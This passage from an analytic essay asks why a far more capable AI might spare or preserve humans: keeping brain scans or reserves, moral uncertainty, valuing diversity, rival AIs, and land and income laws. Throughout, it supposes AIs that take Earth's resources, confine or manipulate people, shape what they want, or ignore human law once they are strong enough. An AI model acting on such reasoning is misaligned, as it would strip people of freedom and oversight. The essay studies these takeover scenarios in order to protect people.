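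| Brain scans | Answers to new questions, and advice with different errors | Anything that still works when the computers fail |
| A managed reserve | A fallback, and a way to check the scans against living people | Ideas that the managers discourage |
| A free society | Ideas that nobody knew to ask for | A guarantee that people will not get in the way |

The first two options would probably use the least land and energy, and each would make the later ones less valuable.

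A more capable AI might also choose between human communities. Weitzman proved that Noah's best plan is to fully protect the favoured species, partially protect at most one other, and leave the rest with the minimum. An AI that followed such a plan might fully protect a few very different cultures, perhaps those of a fishing village and a large city, and abandon neighbouring ones that were too similar to them. Courtois and colleagues point out that this result may not hold if each further gain in safety costs more than the last. The AI might then spread its protection more widely.

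Few of the reasons an AI might find people useful are reasons to preserve a free society. An AI that wanted to study people could use records and a small sample, and one that needed a fallback could keep a hundred crews. The most likely exception is that people may have ideas nobody could have predicted. Suppose one person in a million has an idea in her lifetime that the AI would never have reached. A reserve of 100,000 people would have less than a 10% chance of producing even one such idea, while a population of eight billion could be expected to produce about 8,000. The AI would have a reason to support each additional person as long as a one-in-a-million chance of such an idea was worth more than the resources that person used.

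The system would also have to accept Morris's claim that coercion damages the conditions in which people produce knowledge. Even then, it would have a reason to protect only the freedoms that affect people's ideas. It could let everyone read, argue and experiment without giving them any say in how it governed them.

An AI busy elsewhere might also leave people alone to save the resources it would take to supervise them. People would then have a good deal of freedom, but probably only while they were too weak to threaten the AI.

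If an AI kept people for any of these reasons, it would have to reconsider the decision whenever its machines improved. Some other reasons for keeping people would depend less on their usefulness.

### An AI that is unsure what to want

A developer could build an AI to do what is best for people without telling it exactly what that is. The AI would then be uncertain about its goal, and would have to treat what people said and chose as evidence of what that goal is.

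A more capable AI would have a reason to keep people's moral views independent of one another and of its own, because it could then learn more from whether people agree or disagree. Suppose it asks three residents whether it should dam a river, and each has a 70% chance of giving the right answer, assuming there is one. If they form their opinions separately and all say yes, the odds that yes is right rise by a factor of (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7. If the other two repeat what the first one says, the odds rise by a factor of only about 2.3. If the AI has told all three what to say, it learns nothing from their answers.

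If an AI regards human opinion as evidence about its goal, it has a better reason to leave people free than most of those based on usefulness, because bribing or indoctrinating them would ruin the evidence. This reason applies only to such an AI, and being uncertain about its goal is not enough. For example, an AI that was unsure whether to make paperclips or drawing pins would have no need to consult people.

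The main objection is that the AI might stop being uncertain about what is best, and would then see further disagreement as error. Baum and Owe describe a similar puzzle about moral diversity among people. A variety of moral views in a society may seem good, but anyone who is sure of her own view must think that people with other views are pursuing worse ends.

A defender could reply that new questions keep arising. Nobody in 1800 had an opinion about organ transplants, and people in 2200 may face choices that no record of today's opinions could settle. A developer could also make the AI's goal depend on what living people want, so that their wishes were part of the goal as well as evidence about it. The AI would then always need people, but it might have an incentive to make them want things that were easy to provide. The developer would have to rule that out too, and it is not obvious how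 to define the difference between persuasion and manipulation.

### Valuing diversity for its own sake

An AI that valued human diversity for its own sake would have a reason to preserve it even if people were not useful. Baum and Owe tested their intuitions about whether diversity has this kind of value. In one thought experiment, the universe is about to end and only the contents of a small capsule will survive. They would rather send a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups, even though nobody will ever see the objects. They also prefer a mixture when the objects are of unknown kinds with invented names, which suggests that the preference isn't just about remembering human civilisation.

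However, they found the value of diversity to be weak. They imagined a genie that could rearrange the cosmos in the morally best way, which might mean filling it with copies of whatever arrangement produced the most wellbeing. One of them would use diversity only to break ties, while the other would give up a little wellbeing for it.

The difference between these two views would matter a great deal to people on Earth. An AI that used diversity only as a tiebreaker would take the sunlight that reaches Earth, because leaving it would mean giving up some power. An AI that gave diversity even a small weight might leave it, since it would give up less than a billionth of its power. So the weakness of an AI's preference for diversity is not, by itself, a decisive objection to this route.

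A more serious objection is that an AI could increase diversity by changing or replacing people. Baum and Owe also imagined a box that maximises the diversity of whatever is put into it, and suggested that it might give every person a different second language. An AI with the same aim might prefer thousands of newly designed species to one that evolved. It might also stop people from becoming more alike. Baum and Owe discuss a thought experiment by Neil Levy in which the members of a minority culture willingly and painlessly join the majority, and perhaps live better as a result. Many people feel that something would be lost, but an AI that prevented it would keep those people in a culture they wanted to leave.

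One reply is that the AI could value existing people for their history. Baum and Owe give the example of Napoleon's hat, which is valuable because he wore it. An exact copy would lack that value. Likewise, an AI that valued humanity as the species that built it would not accept designed minds as a substitute, however varied they were. But it could still confine people, as collectors keep such hats in glass cases. To leave people free, the AI would also have to care about what they wanted.

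### Rival AIs that check one another

People might be safer among several AIs that could not overpower one another. Suppose two AIs have 49 and 48 units of strength, people have 3, and any alliance with more than half of the total wins. Neither AI can win alone, but either can win with people's help, so people are as useful an ally as the other AI. A community that one AI disliked might also find protection with another, which would help preserve different ways of life.

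This works only while the rivals are closely matched. If they had 60 and 37 units, the stronger would not need anyone's help. As AI systems grew more powerful, people's share of the total would shrink, and people could tip the balance only if the two AIs were almost exactly equal. The rivals could also make peace and divide people's land between them. Until then, competition might make sparing people a greater disadvantage, because an AI that left good land to farmers could fall behind one that did not.

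In online discussions of the sunlight argument, one participant suggested that an AI would still have to consider its reputation. If it killed the species that made it, any other AI it met, including one built by aliens, would see it as one that betrays those who help it. Another participant replied that to a superintelligence, humans would be more like rocks than like partners in a bargain, so destroying them would not show how it treated its equals. This objection is strong, but the AI could not be certain that other AIs would agree. Sparing people might be a precaution that used few of its resources, especially if it had already spread well beyond Earth.

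### Rights and roles that last

People could also try to secure their place through law while AI systems still depend on them. Smith, for example, proposes limiting the land and energy that data centres can use. A law that reserved farmland for people would protect them however little they contributed and leave them free to live in different ways.

Ordinary property rights might not be enough. Smith notes that agricultural companies use most of the water in the Colorado River, which has sometimes left nearby households short. Growing crops for sale is also thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century. In both cases, resources went to distant buyers who could pay more. People could also lose their land through bad bargains. One participant in the sunlight discussion compared them to a dog with the legal right to own a house, which could not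 tell whether a contract was fair and would probably soon lose the house. The participant suggested giving people a regular income, so that no single mistake would ruin them. A law could also forbid the sale of some land, as many countries do with national parks.

The main objection to all such laws is that a far more capable system could repeal or ignore them. It might have a reason not to if AI systems relied on the same laws in dealing with one another. An AI that seized a village's fields because the villagers were weak would show weaker AIs that their property was unsafe too. But this reason would disappear if one AI became strong enough to do without the others' cooperation, or if the AIs agreed on separate laws for themselves. The laws would protect people best if the same legal system covered the rights of both people and AIs, and if it was in place before AI could manage without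 human labour.

Roles in government would be harder to preserve. A law might require a human official to approve every new reservoir, but if she could no longer follow the engineering well enough to judge whether the dam would hold, her signature would become a formality. It would be better to ask her to find out whether the people in the valley have agreed to leave, which she could still do.
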